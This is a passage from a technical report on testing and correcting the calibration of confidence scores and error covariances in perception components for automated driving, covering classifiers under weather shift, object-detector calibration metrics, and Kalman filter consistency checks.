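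These classifiers had fixed encoders with a simple layer on top. Full retraining might change the result, but many developers use foundation models in the way tested here.

### Language and vision-language models as components

A vision-language model classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions, so a developer can use it on new classes without training it on them. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% for this use across ten image collections. The ECE for individual collections ranges from 1.6% on pictures of everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite images, so a developer can learn little from an average over public benchmarks about how well calibrated the model will be for a particular camera and task.

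Fine-tuning a language model can damage its calibration. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on multiple-choice science questions, its calibration was best early in training, as with their image classifiers. A developer who fine-tunes such a model should therefore measure calibration at several points in training instead of testing only the last version. The experiment doesn't show how the much larger models now in use behave.

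Both results concern scores computed from logits. If a supplier provides only text, the developer may instead ask the model to state its confidence, for example "90%". The shift experiments above give no direct evidence about such percentages. The model generates them as text, and learning to predict text does not by itself make them match how often the answers are correct. The developer has to test them like any other score and can correct them with isotonic regression or histogram binning, since there are no logits to divide by a temperature. Most of the percentages will probably be round numbers, which creates ties and makes the ranking coarse. The wording of the request may also affect the percentages, so that wording belongs under version control with the model.

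### A test procedure

1. List the conditions in the operational design domain that could affect the component, such as rain, fog, low sun, darkness, dirt on the lens, new regions and replacement cameras. Include conditions just outside it, because the vehicle may enter them before it notices.
2. For each one, write down whether it changes the inputs, the class frequencies, the relation between input and label, or several of these.
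3. Grade the severity in physical units, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour. Lehmann and colleagues point out that their severity 3 is not the same physical intensity in every dataset, so a grade like that can't define an operating limit.
4. Test the frozen component at every grade, both with and without its recalibration, since the recalibration may do harm at the upper grades.
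5. Report accuracy, mean score and signed calibration error side by side, along with the number of errors above each threshold in use.
6. Find the grade at which the scores stop falling although accuracy is still falling.
7. Repeat this for likely combinations, such as rain at night.

Here is an invented result for fog. As before, a negative signed error means overconfidence. (Lehmann and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

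| Visibility | Accuracy | Mean score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 400 m | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| 200 m | 0.85 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| 100 m | 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| 50 m | 0.45 | 0.83 | −0.38 |

As visibility drops to 200 metres, the confidence score falls almost as fast as accuracy, so software that uses the score can react to the fog. Between 200 and 100 metres, accuracy drops by 15 points but the score drops by only 4. Below 100 metres, the score barely changes. The developer should test more grades of fog between 200 and 100 metres, and until then should trust the score only when visibility is at least 200 metres.

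Neither accuracy nor ECE would be enough alone. Accuracy doesn't show whether the rest of the system gets a warning, and the ECE of an underconfident network can improve while its accuracy falls sharply. With 1,000 independent images per grade, an accuracy of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way. That many images are enough to locate the limit, but far too few to support a score of 0.999.

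### What artificial fog shows about real fog

An artificial corruption leaves the scene and the label unchanged, so any difference in the result comes from the corruption. It also avoids the cost of relabeling the images. This makes it a good way to test whether a component's scores change at all when information disappears from the image.

A filter that whitens the whole image equally is a poor way to predict the calibration error on a foggy road. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, scatters the light from headlamps and changes who is on the road, and the filter reproduces none of this. Rain adds drops on the lens and reflections on the asphalt. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that findings on synthetic shifts may not hold on realistic ones, and most earlier studies of calibration under shift used only artificial corruptions.

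A failure on artificial fog is therefore a reason to collect real fog data at that severity, though real data is still needed after a pass. Testers should add the corruption to the raw sensor data, before the software normalises the image, as Lehmann and colleagues did. A vehicle normalises foggy images with statistics from its training data, and the test should include this mismatch because it is part of the problem.

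A developer testing a new camera can mount it beside the old one, record the same drives with both and reuse most of the labels. The paired recordings show directly how much the scores and accuracy have changed, so simulation is rarely worth the trouble.

### Calibrating on mixed conditions

The simplest remedy is to include fog, rain and darkness in the data used to fit the correction. This relies on the data containing the conditions the vehicle will meet, in about the right proportions. Artificially altered images help only as far as they resemble images taken in the real conditions.

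Even then, one correction has to serve conditions that need different ones. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works this out exactly for a simple network that classifies the points of a graph, such as the accounts in a payment network. If the network is calibrated at first and its log-odds for an output are t, then after the shift the output is correct with probability

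σ(κ · t), where σ turns log-odds into a probability, as before

κ depends on how the data have changed. If κ is below 1, the network is overconfident, and a temperature of 1/κ corrects it completely. Suppose fog reduced κ to 0.5 for a camera network. Outputs scored 0.95 would be correct 81% of the time, and the right temperature would be 2, compared with 1 in clear weather. A compromise temperature of 1.4 would turn 0.95 into 0.89 in both conditions, which is 6 percentage points too low in clear weather and 8 too high in fog.

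Choosing the right temperature for each condition requires knowing the component's accuracy under that condition. Bahi tried to estimate that accuracy without labels. The method halved the calibration gap on synthetic data but was unreliable on five real graphs, where a temperature based on the true accuracy worked every time.

A less demanding variant adds a few images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, and for single networks this was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift. The method assumes that a network that learns to lower its scores on irrelevant images will also lower them on difficult relevant ones. It tended to worsen calibration somewhat on familiar data, and for ensembles it made the trade-off between calibration on familiar data and calibration under shift worse.

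### Importance weighting

If only the inputs change, the developer can reuse the old labelled data by giving each example the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common the input was in the old data and q(x) how common it is in operation. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the weighted calibration loss on the old data then equals the loss on the new data. For the fleet that moves from 20% to 60% night driving, day images get a weight of 0.5 and night images a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy at a score of 0.9 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.70 = 0.80, which is the correct figure. The price is precision, because 1,000 images weighted this way give about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. And the result is still an average, too high for night and too low for day.

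Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for camera images. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimates their ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which takes no labels from the road:

w(x) = (number of old inputs / number of new inputs) × P(new | x) / P(old | x)

*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) states the two assumptions behind this weighting. The relation between input and label must stay the same, and the weights must have an upper bound, which means that anything common in operation also occurs reasonably often in the old data. The second assumption fails if it snows in operation but the old data contain no snowy images to weight. A classifier that can always tell the old data from the operational data is a sign of this problem.

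Very large weights make the result depend on a few images. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), which uses the same weights to detect anomalies, limits them to the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. That steadies the estimate but biases it towards the old conditions. In the night-driving example, lowering the weight from 3 to 2 would raise the estimated accuracy from 0.80 to about 0.83.

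*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) presents a newer method for changed inputs and tests it on networks trained on photographs and then given sketches to classify. The networks' ECE was above 55% without correction and often below 15% with it, but an error of 15 points is still far too large for fusion software or a planner.

### Monitors that withdraw trust in the score

The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar conditions and stop relying on the score. An input monitor might measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. When the distance is too large, the system ignores the confidence score or caps it at a low value, and uses another sensor or the fallback. Lehmann and colleagues suggest such monitors because the score itself gave no warning in their tests, though they leave open whether monitors would improve calibration.

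A monitor of this kind works only if inputs with untrustworthy scores also register as unusual. Their own measurements give some reason to doubt that they do. Corruption changed the features of the satellite encoders less than those of the other encoders (similarity to the clean-image features was 0.82 against 0.61, where 1 means the same structure). But the satellite encoders lost just as much information about the correct class, and the classifiers on top of them were more overconfident. A monitor that reads the features of such a network may therefore miss harmful corruption. In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, such detectors also usually did worse than the plain softmax score on corrupted images.

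A sensor that measures the condition directly, such as a visibility sensor for fog, avoids this weakness but covers only the conditions someone thought of, so using both kinds seems sensible.

The developer can evaluate the monitor in the same graded test as the component, by recording the share of images the monitor flags at each grade and the component's signed error on the images it does not flag. In the fog example, if the monitor flags 60% of the images at 100 metres but the component is still overconfident by 14 points on the other 40%, the vehicle needs a different signal to trigger slowing down.

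## Calibrating object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong. An object detector returns a list of boxes, and the number of boxes varies between images. Someone has to choose a rule for which boxes count as correct, and the list doesn't include objects that the detector missed.

### From raw boxes to correct detections

A detection network typically outputs several boxes for the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression, the usual clean-up step, keeps the box with the highest score and discards others that overlap it too much. An evaluator then matches the remaining boxes to the labelled objects. A detection is correct if its class is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with an object of that class exceeds a threshold. Only one detection per object can count as correct, so a second box on the same pedestrian is a false detection.

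The clean-up step that removes duplicate detections affects calibration. Suppose 100 detections have a score of 0.9 and 90 of them are correct. If a looser setting lets through 20 duplicates with the same score, only 90 of 120 are correct, or 75%, although the network hasn't changed. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that post-processing in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, turned underconfident object scores into overconfident ones. Developers should therefore fit and test any calibration correction on the boxes that remain after clean-up.

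DETR, a transformer-based detector, and its successors output a fixed number of boxes, typically hundreds. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) show in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* that these networks learn to give one box per object a well-calibrated score and to push the scores of the other boxes towards zero, even when those boxes are also in the right place. In operation nobody can tell for certain which box is the calibrated one, so the rule that selects boxes needs testing together with the network.

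### The same detections at two IoU thresholds

In an invented example, a detector outputs ten "pedestrian" detections, each with a score of 0.80. Their IoUs with real pedestrians are 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41 and 0. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, eight of the ten are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. At 0.75, only five are correct, so the same scores are 30 percentage points too high.

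Real detectors show the same effect. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) tested a Faster R-CNN on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. The average gap between the detector's confidence scores and the share of its detections that were correct was 19.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75.

The right IoU threshold depends on what the vehicle does with the box. Braking for a pedestrian requires only a rough position, while driving through a narrow gap requires an accurate one. The same position error also lowers IoU much more for a small box than for a large one. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) calculates that a shift of two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically leaves an IoU of 0.87 for a box of 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for one of 4 by 12. A detector can thus look overconfident about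 distant pedestrians mainly because of the matching rule.

They replace IoU with a similarity that falls as the distance in pixels between the boxes grows. In infrared images taken from drones, this rule accepts 83.8% of the detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other labelled person competing for the match. But it may be too generous, because with their settings a box of the right size can be more than ten pixels off and still pass, even if it doesn't touch a person four pixels wide. For a vehicle, a limit in metres is easier to justify. In the stop-sign example, SR3 already requires a position within 1.2 metres.

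### Detection ECE

A detector has no accuracy in the classifier's sense, because nobody can count all the places where it correctly drew no box. Küppers and colleagues therefore use precision, the share of detections that are correct. They call a detector calibrated if

P(detection correct | score = s, class = y, box = r) = s

for every score, class and box, where r contains the position of the box's centre, its width and its height. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) measures the departure from this:

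D-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |prec_b − s_b|

Here prec_b is the precision in bin b, and the other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary ECE. An analyst can bin detections by score alone or by score, position and size. In the second case, one bin might hold narrow boxes near the left edge of the image with scores between 0.8 and 0.9.

Küppers and colleagues found larger errors near the edges of the image, which is where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may first appear. They then compared corrections that use only the score with corrections that also use the box. These are their results for SSD, a fast detector, with beta calibration and an IoU threshold of 0.6:

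| Correction | D-ECE, bins by score and position | D-ECE, bins by score and size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| Uses the score only | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Also uses the box property in the column | 6.0% | 4.7% |

Adding the size more than halved the remaining error, while adding the position made no difference. The size helped less for the other two detectors tested. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* also reports that correcting scores by size barely changed the average precision of two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. A developer should check for a size bias before adding a correction for it.

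Part of the remaining error in the table is probably due to chance. Eight bins each for score, width and height make 512 bins in total, many of which will contain few detections. Five bins each for the score and all four box properties make 3,125. Lane calls this the main disadvantage of D-ECE. For most test sets, three or four size bands and a separate strip along the image edges would be more practical. D-ECE values computed with different bins are also not comparable.

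### Localisation-aware calibration error

Two detectors can have the same precision although one places its boxes much more accurately. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore require the score to match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct detections. For each class, their localisation-aware error (LaECE) is

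LaECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |prec_b × IoU_b − s_b|

and the final figure is the average over classes. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, propose a variant, LaECE₀, that drops the IoU threshold. The score should then match the average IoU of all detections, and a detection that hits nothing counts as zero.

For the ten detections above, all scored 0.80, the measures give different verdicts:

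| Measure | What the score should be | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE at IoU 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| D-ECE at IoU 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| LaECE at IoU 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.775 = 0.62 | 0.18 |
| LaECE₀ | 0.66 | 0.14 |

Kuzucu and colleagues prefer LaECE₀ because it makes the score more informative about box quality. That suits software that chooses between overlapping boxes or decides which ones to keep in a limited object database. It doesn't suit fusion, trackers that add up log-odds, or planners that weigh harm, because these need the probability of an event. A localisation-aware score of 0.6 can belong to a pedestrian who is certainly there but has a loose box, or to a detection that is false 40% of the time but has a perfectly placed box when the object is real. Fusion software would treat both as a 40% chance that nobody is there. Fusion, trackers and planners of this kind therefore need D-ECE at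 a stated matching rule.

Kuzucu and colleagues also object to averaging the error over several IoU thresholds, as *Beyond Classification* (2023) does. In the example, the gaps at thresholds 0.5 and 0.75 average 0.15 for every score between 0.50 and 0.80, so the average cannot be used to choose the best score. A report should list the error at each threshold separately.

### How evaluations have misled

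The most common evaluation before 2024 computed D-ECE on detections with scores above 0.30, but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring detections per image. The two metrics therefore covered different sets of detections, and a vehicle might use neither set.

The ranking of methods also depended on the fixed threshold. Cal-DETR adds a calibration term to the training loss. When Kuzucu and colleagues varied the threshold, Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE only at 0.30, and temperature scaling clearly beat it at every other threshold.

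Low-scoring detections distort the result in another way. Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes, one pixel in size and with a score of 0, to a detector's output. Such boxes are always wrong, so a score of 0 is perfectly calibrated. Adding them lowered LaECE without changing average precision. Adding 90 of them to the ten detections above would lower LaECE from 0.18 to 0.018. Real detectors also produce many surplus low-scoring boxes. ATSS, for example, returned an average of 86.4 boxes per COCO image, although the images contain 7.3 objects on average.

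The remedy is to evaluate each detector at the threshold where it will operate. Oksuz and colleagues choose that threshold by minimising the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error:

LRP = (false detections + missed objects + location errors of correct detections) / (false detections + missed objects + correct detections)

Localization Recall Precision (LRP) error, in which each location error lies between 0 and 1, was lowest at a confidence threshold of about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. At those thresholds, both detectors returned about six boxes per image. LRP gives equal weight to missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there, so a safety engineer should set the threshold according to the harm each error would cause.

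Kuzucu and colleagues found two more faults in earlier comparisons:

- **Unsuitable data for the correction.** Isotonic regression fitted on a different photograph collection gave a D-ECE of 14.2% on COCO, worse than the 12.8% without any correction. Fitted on held-out COCO images, it gave 1.3%.
- **Undertrained baselines.** On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Cal-DETR appeared to reduce the D-ECE of its underlying detector from 13.8% to 8.4%. After longer training on larger images, the plain detector had 2.9% and Cal-DETR 4.0%.

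### Simple corrections against calibration losses

With suitable data, correcting the scores after training worked far better than changing the training loss. The table gives Kuzucu and colleagues' results for Deformable DETR on COCO, with a score threshold of 0.30 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. BPC is another training loss that penalises miscalibration.

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 13.2% |
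| BPC loss | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7% | 12.9% |
| Platt scaling, fitted to correctness | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to correctness | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to IoU | 10.2% | 8.9% |

A confidence score calibrated to the probability that an object exists is a poor estimate of the quality of its bounding box, and vice versa. If some consumers of the detector's output need the probability and others need the box quality, the detector should output a separate score for each.

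Platt scaling has an advantage over temperature scaling for object detectors. A detector usually gives each class its own yes-or-no score. Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but the constant in Platt scaling can shift it. On Cityscapes, adding the constant reduced LaECE₀ from 12.7% to 9.6%.

Isotonic regression reduced the LaECE₀ of 14 detectors from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%, with almost no effect on accuracy. It also reduced LaECE₀ from 18.5% to 10.0% on Cityscapes images with simulated fog, but raised it from 16.4% to 17.2% on photographs from a different collection.

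Zhang and Su accept that simple corrections beat Cal-DETR, but argue that no later correction can undo training on wrong labels. In their low-contrast infrared images, the BPC loss raised LaECE from 0.069 to 0.076 when it used IoU to measure correctness. Replacing IoU with their own similarity measure gave a lower LaECE than IoU did, and isotonic regression lowered the calibration error further. Their argument is convincing for people who are only a few pixels wide in the image, and it supports using isotonic regression in addition to better training labels.

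### Uncertainty about the box

A score can't express whether a box is likely to be too far left or too close. Probabilistic detectors therefore also output a variance σ² for each coordinate, which a tracker can use to weight the measurement. They usually learn it from the Gaussian likelihood. For a predicted coordinate x̂ and a true value x, the loss is, apart from a constant,

L = (x̂ − x)² / (2σ²) + ½ · ln σ²

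The fraction penalises a σ that is small compared with the error, and the logarithm penalises a large σ. For an error of 0.4 metres, the loss is 5.7 if σ is 0.1 metres, −0.4 if σ is 0.4 and 0.5 if σ is 1.6. Over many similar objects, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error.

As with cross-entropy, this holds for the training data, but errors on new data may be larger. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) reports miscalibrated box uncertainties in a detector that uses LiDAR, a laser scanner, and presents three recalibration methods that reduced the problem.

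To check the variances, an analyst takes these steps for each coordinate:

1. Divide each error by its predicted σ.
2. Choose a nominal coverage, such as 90%, and look up the matching limit of the normal distribution (1.645 for 90%).
3. Count the share of divided errors within that limit.
4. Repeat for other coverages and compare nominal with observed.

If errors are normally distributed and every σ is half as large as it should be, the intervals contain the truth much too rarely:

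| Nominal coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 67% |

The miscalibration area, which is the area between the observed and nominal curves, is 0 for perfect coverage and about 0.20 here. Multiplying every σ by 2 would correct the miscalibration.

Interval coverage has to be checked separately for each box coordinate and distance band. Cameras measure direction more accurately than distance, so average coverage could be right while the intervals for distance are too narrow. Six independent 95% intervals all contain their true coordinates only 74% of the time. Conformal prediction can instead size the whole box for a chosen coverage.

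Only matched detections have a true box for comparison. If the matching rule rejects boxes more than 2 metres off, the detections with the worst position errors are counted as false and left out of the coverage figures. A coverage result should therefore be reported with the matching rule and the detector's precision.

### 3D detection under changed conditions

In *Query2Uncertainty* (May 2026), Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues calibrated both the scores and the box variances of 3D detectors. They tested one camera detector and one LiDAR detector on nuScenes, a collection of city drives recorded with six cameras and LiDAR. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the rest. To test changed conditions, they applied ten artificial corruptions at three severities. In a separate test, they trained and calibrated on data from Boston and tested on data from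 Singapore.

Their method adjusts the correction to how familiar each object looks. Inside these detectors, every candidate object has a vector of features called a query. A density model estimates how common similar queries were among correct detections in training. If z is the query's density relative to the average in the calibration data, the temperature for that object becomes

T(z) = T · [1 + γ · tanh(a · z)]

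The fitted number a sets how strongly familiarity affects the temperature, and γ limits how far the temperature can change. With T = 2 and γ = 0.3, for example, it stays between 1.4 and 2.6. Isotonic regression uses a weighted sum of score and density instead of the score alone. The box variances get a similar limited adjustment.

They matched detections by the distance between centres and averaged D-ECE over classes and over score thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, so no single threshold decides the result. These are the D-ECE values with isotonic regression:

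| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, normal | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| One for all classes | 7.5% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| One per class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| One per class, with density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary corrections perform about the same as the uncorrected model under corruption. Their results support this only for the camera detector with one correction for all classes. Fitting a separate correction for each class brought most of the improvement, and adding the density then reduced D-ECE by only about 0.2 points.

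The density helped more in other tests. In Singapore, it lowered the camera detector's D-ECE from 5.1% to 3.6%; the uncorrected figure was 10.1%. For the position of boxes from corrupted LiDAR data, the miscalibration area was 6.4% uncorrected, 5.3% with an ordinary correction per class and 4.0% with density. The density model took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre processor. A simpler density model took 0.6 milliseconds, but left the camera detector's D-ECE under corruption at 7.4%, the same as without density. A developer should therefore fit corrections per class first, then test whether density improves calibration enough to justify the extra computation.

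Training losses and ensembles did poorly. Cal-DETR had a D-ECE of 9.3% on normal camera data, worse than no correction. An ensemble of six networks had 9.1%, and its mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2%. Beemelmanns and colleagues explain that merging the networks' boxes combined neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. The good results ensembles achieve with classifiers therefore don't automatically carry over to detectors.

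### Missed objects

Calibrating a detector's scores does not account for the objects it misses. If a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and its scores for those 60 are calibrated, its D-ECE is zero even though it missed the other 40. Because missed objects have no scores, Küppers and colleagues could not calibrate against recall (the share of real objects found). In Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison, Co-DETR had the lowest LaECE₀ after correction but still missed 22.7% of the objects at its operating threshold.

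Park and colleagues point out that a developer can improve D-ECE and LaECE by discarding nearly all detections. They propose an object-level calibration error, which groups predictions by real object and penalises every miss. This helps when choosing a threshold, but better confidence scores can offset additional misses in the combined figure, so it can't replace a separate limit on missed objects.

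Fusion software also needs the camera's miss rate to interpret an empty detection list. Suppose the camera detects 90% of the pedestrians in a region and falsely reports one in 5% of empty regions. The absence of a detection then multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. If the radar gives a 90% probability of a pedestrian, the fused probability is 49%. Software that treated the missing box as a camera probability of 0.1% would arrive at less than 1%, assuming an even prior. The miss rate varies with distance and occlusion, so the software needs separate values for different distances and levels of occlusion.

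### From matching rule to report

1. Ask what each consumer means by a correct detection, and write the matching rule accordingly: the class, the IoU or distance limit, and the treatment of duplicates.
2. Freeze the network, the clean-up step and the rule that selects boxes.
3. Recalibrate on held-out drives as for a classifier, but fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the final detections, separately for each class that has enough data. Leave out the clutter of very low scores, and apply the same cut-off in operation.
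4. Set the operating threshold on the corrected scores, using the harm from missed and false objects.
5. On separate test drives, report D-ECE at the chosen matching rule, at one stricter rule and at several score thresholds. Give the direction of the error and the number of detections per image.
6. Repeat this by box size, distance and position in the image. Add box properties to the correction if it leaves a bias that is larger than chance, then test again on new data.
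7. If the detector outputs variances, compare nominal and observed coverage for each coordinate and distance band.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 under the changed conditions that the vehicle may meet, with the correction unchanged.
9. Next to every calibration figure, give the share of real objects missed, by class, distance and occlusion, at the same threshold and matching rule.

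## Checking the error covariances given to a Kalman filter

Some object detectors estimate a variance for each coordinate of a box. For the others, the developer has to supply one. Either way, the variance usually goes to a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for estimating an object's position and speed from a series of noisy measurements. The filter uses the variance to calculate how far each new measurement should move its estimate and how accurate the new estimate is. A wrong variance therefore makes the calculated accuracy wrong too.

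### One update in one dimension

Suppose a filter estimates a pedestrian's position along the road. From earlier frames it predicts a position x̂ with error variance P, and the detector then measures a position z with error variance R. The difference z − x̂ is called the innovation. The filter adds a share K of it, the gain, to the prediction:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x̂ + K · (z − x̂)

reported variance = (1 − K) · P

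If the prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, K is 0.5 and the new estimate lies halfway between them. The smaller R is, the closer the estimate moves to the measurement.

Let P be 1 m², and let the detector report R = 0.25 m² when its errors really have a variance of 1 m². The gain is then 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the filter reports a variance of 0.20. The actual error combines the remaining part of the prediction's error with the share K of the measurement's error:

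actual variance = (1 − K)² · P + K² · R(true) = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68

| | Detector reports 0.25 | Detector reports 1 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance that the filter reports | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Actual error variance | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The wrong variance reduces accuracy fairly little. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (Jiang, Tao and Moura, 2026) gives the general rule that the extra error variance is the squared error in the gain times the true variance of the innovation. Here that is 0.3² × 2 = 0.18, so the typical position error rises only from 0.71 to 0.82 metres, which a test of average accuracy might not flag. But the actual variance is 3.4 times the reported one. A planner that keeps clear of the filter's 95% interval, which is 0.88 metres either way, would avoid a region that contains the pedestrian only 71% of the time.

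### Gating

A tracker also has to decide which detection belongs to which object. It usually does this with a gate, a limit on how far a detection may lie from the prediction. For a single coordinate, a 95% gate accepts a detection if its squared innovation is at most 3.84 times the reported innovation variance, P + R.

In the example, the filter reports an innovation variance of 1.25, but the actual variance is 2. The gate therefore rejects about 12% of valid measurements instead of 5%. Depending on the tracker, a rejected detection is either lost or starts a second track for the same pedestrian.

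This gets somewhat worse in later frames, because the next prediction starts from an estimate that is less accurate than reported. If the pedestrian's movement adds 0.8 m² of uncertainty between frames, the reported prediction variance returns to 1 each time, while the actual variance settles at about 1.5. The gate would then reject about 17% of valid measurements.

According to *Albireo* (2026), standard video trackers use the covariance mainly for gating. *Albireo* presents a system that saves energy by running the detector only when the covariance has grown enough. If that covariance were too small, the system would skip frames in which it needed a new detection.

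### NEES and NIS

Two statistics compare the errors with the covariance that the filter reports. For a single coordinate, each is a squared difference divided by the variance reported for it. For several coordinates, the formulas are

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) compares e, the difference between the filter's estimate and the true state, with P, the covariance reported for that estimate. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) does the same with the innovation ν and its reported covariance S. As Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, NEES requires ground truth, which is often unavailable, while a vehicle can compute NIS as it drives.

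If all the filter's assumptions hold, NEES averages the number of estimated quantities and NIS averages the number of measured ones. Both are 1 in the example, where the actual values are

NEES = 0.68 / 0.20 = 3.4

NIS = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6

Each statistic follows a chi-square distribution when the errors are normally distributed, which gives limits for the average over N independent values. For one coordinate, 95% of averages from a correct filter lie within these limits:

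| Values averaged | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 5.02 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

A value above the upper limit means the filter is overconfident, and a value below the lower limit means its covariance is too large. Ten innovations are too few to detect an average NIS of 1.6, but 100 would detect it about nine times in ten. An engineer can average NIS over successive frames because a correct filter's innovations are uncorrelated. Its estimation errors are correlated from frame to frame, so the NEES values should come from different objects or drives.

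The gate can bias the NIS test because it removes the largest innovations. In the example, NIS averages 0.92 when computed only from the detections that passed the gate, so the filter looks slightly cautious although it is badly overconfident. NIS should therefore include rejected detections, provided that someone has confirmed which object they belong to.

Averages over different conditions can also mislead. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains that when a detector does not output a variance, developers commonly use a fixed covariance equal to the mean squared error on a training set. Suppose the error variance is 0.04 m² for near pedestrians and 4 m² for equally many distant ones. The fixed value would be 2.02 m², which is about 50 times too large for the near pedestrians and about half the correct size for the distant ones. Yet the squared errors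 divided by this value average exactly 1.

Errors in the reported covariance can also cancel between directions. In *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications*, Forsling, Julier and Hendeby (2024) call an estimate conservative if the reported covariance is at least as large as the true one in every direction. In their example, two errors have variances of 8 and 2 and a covariance of 1, while the filter reports the same variances and no covariance. NEES averages 2, the correct value for two quantities, but the actual variance is 25% larger than reported in one direction and 25% smaller in another. They propose averaging the normalised errors as a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the highest ratio of actual to reported variance in any direction.

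Neither statistic identifies the cause of a problem. Griebel, Müller and colleagues therefore designed a monitor that separately checks the assumed measurement noise, detection rate and false-detection rate (*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic*, 2022). The monitor detected violations of these assumptions in simulations meant to resemble bad weather.

### What the filter assumes about a network's errors

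A Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors average zero, have a known covariance and are uncorrelated over time. Cima and colleagues add that the errors must be uncorrelated with the filter's starting error and with the object's unpredictable movements. They advise that the calibration of class scores "should always be carefully analyzed" and note that the same issues affect numerical outputs such as box coordinates.

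Cima and colleagues advise developers to look for systematic errors, since a low average error doesn't rule them out, and to remove them by correcting the training or its data. If that fails, they advise finding the kinds of input where the errors occur and dealing with those separately. Developers can then test statistically whether the remaining errors average zero, both across the whole operating domain and within parts of it.

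A known covariance is also hard to supply because detectors measure in pixels and trackers often work in metres. Suppose a pedestrian 100 metres away is 20 pixels tall, and the tracker infers the distance from that height. A box 2 pixels too tall gives 91 metres and one 2 pixels too short gives 111 metres, so symmetric errors in pixels become lopsided in metres. Most filters for such measurements approximate the relation between state and measurement only around the predicted state. Jiang and colleagues identify this as a source of overconfidence, and their method repeats the approximation at several nearby states. In simulations of two systems, with 300 random set-ups each, it maintained typical accuracy and made the reported covariance match the errors much better.

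Of the filter's assumptions, a network is most likely to break the one that errors in successive frames are independent. It normally gives the same output for the same image, and frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the bottom of the box may be too high in every frame until the pedestrian moves. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022), which analyses a popular video tracker, assumes independent detection errors and calls this reasonable. That may be true for the small jitter of box edges, but not for errors that come from the scene or from gaps in the training data.

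In an invented example, a detector measures the map position of a stop sign in 25 frames, while the car's own position is known exactly. The detector's errors have a variance of 0.25 m², which it reports correctly, so each measurement is calibrated individually. But half of the variance comes from an error that is the same in all 25 frames, such as a wrong assumption about the sign's size.

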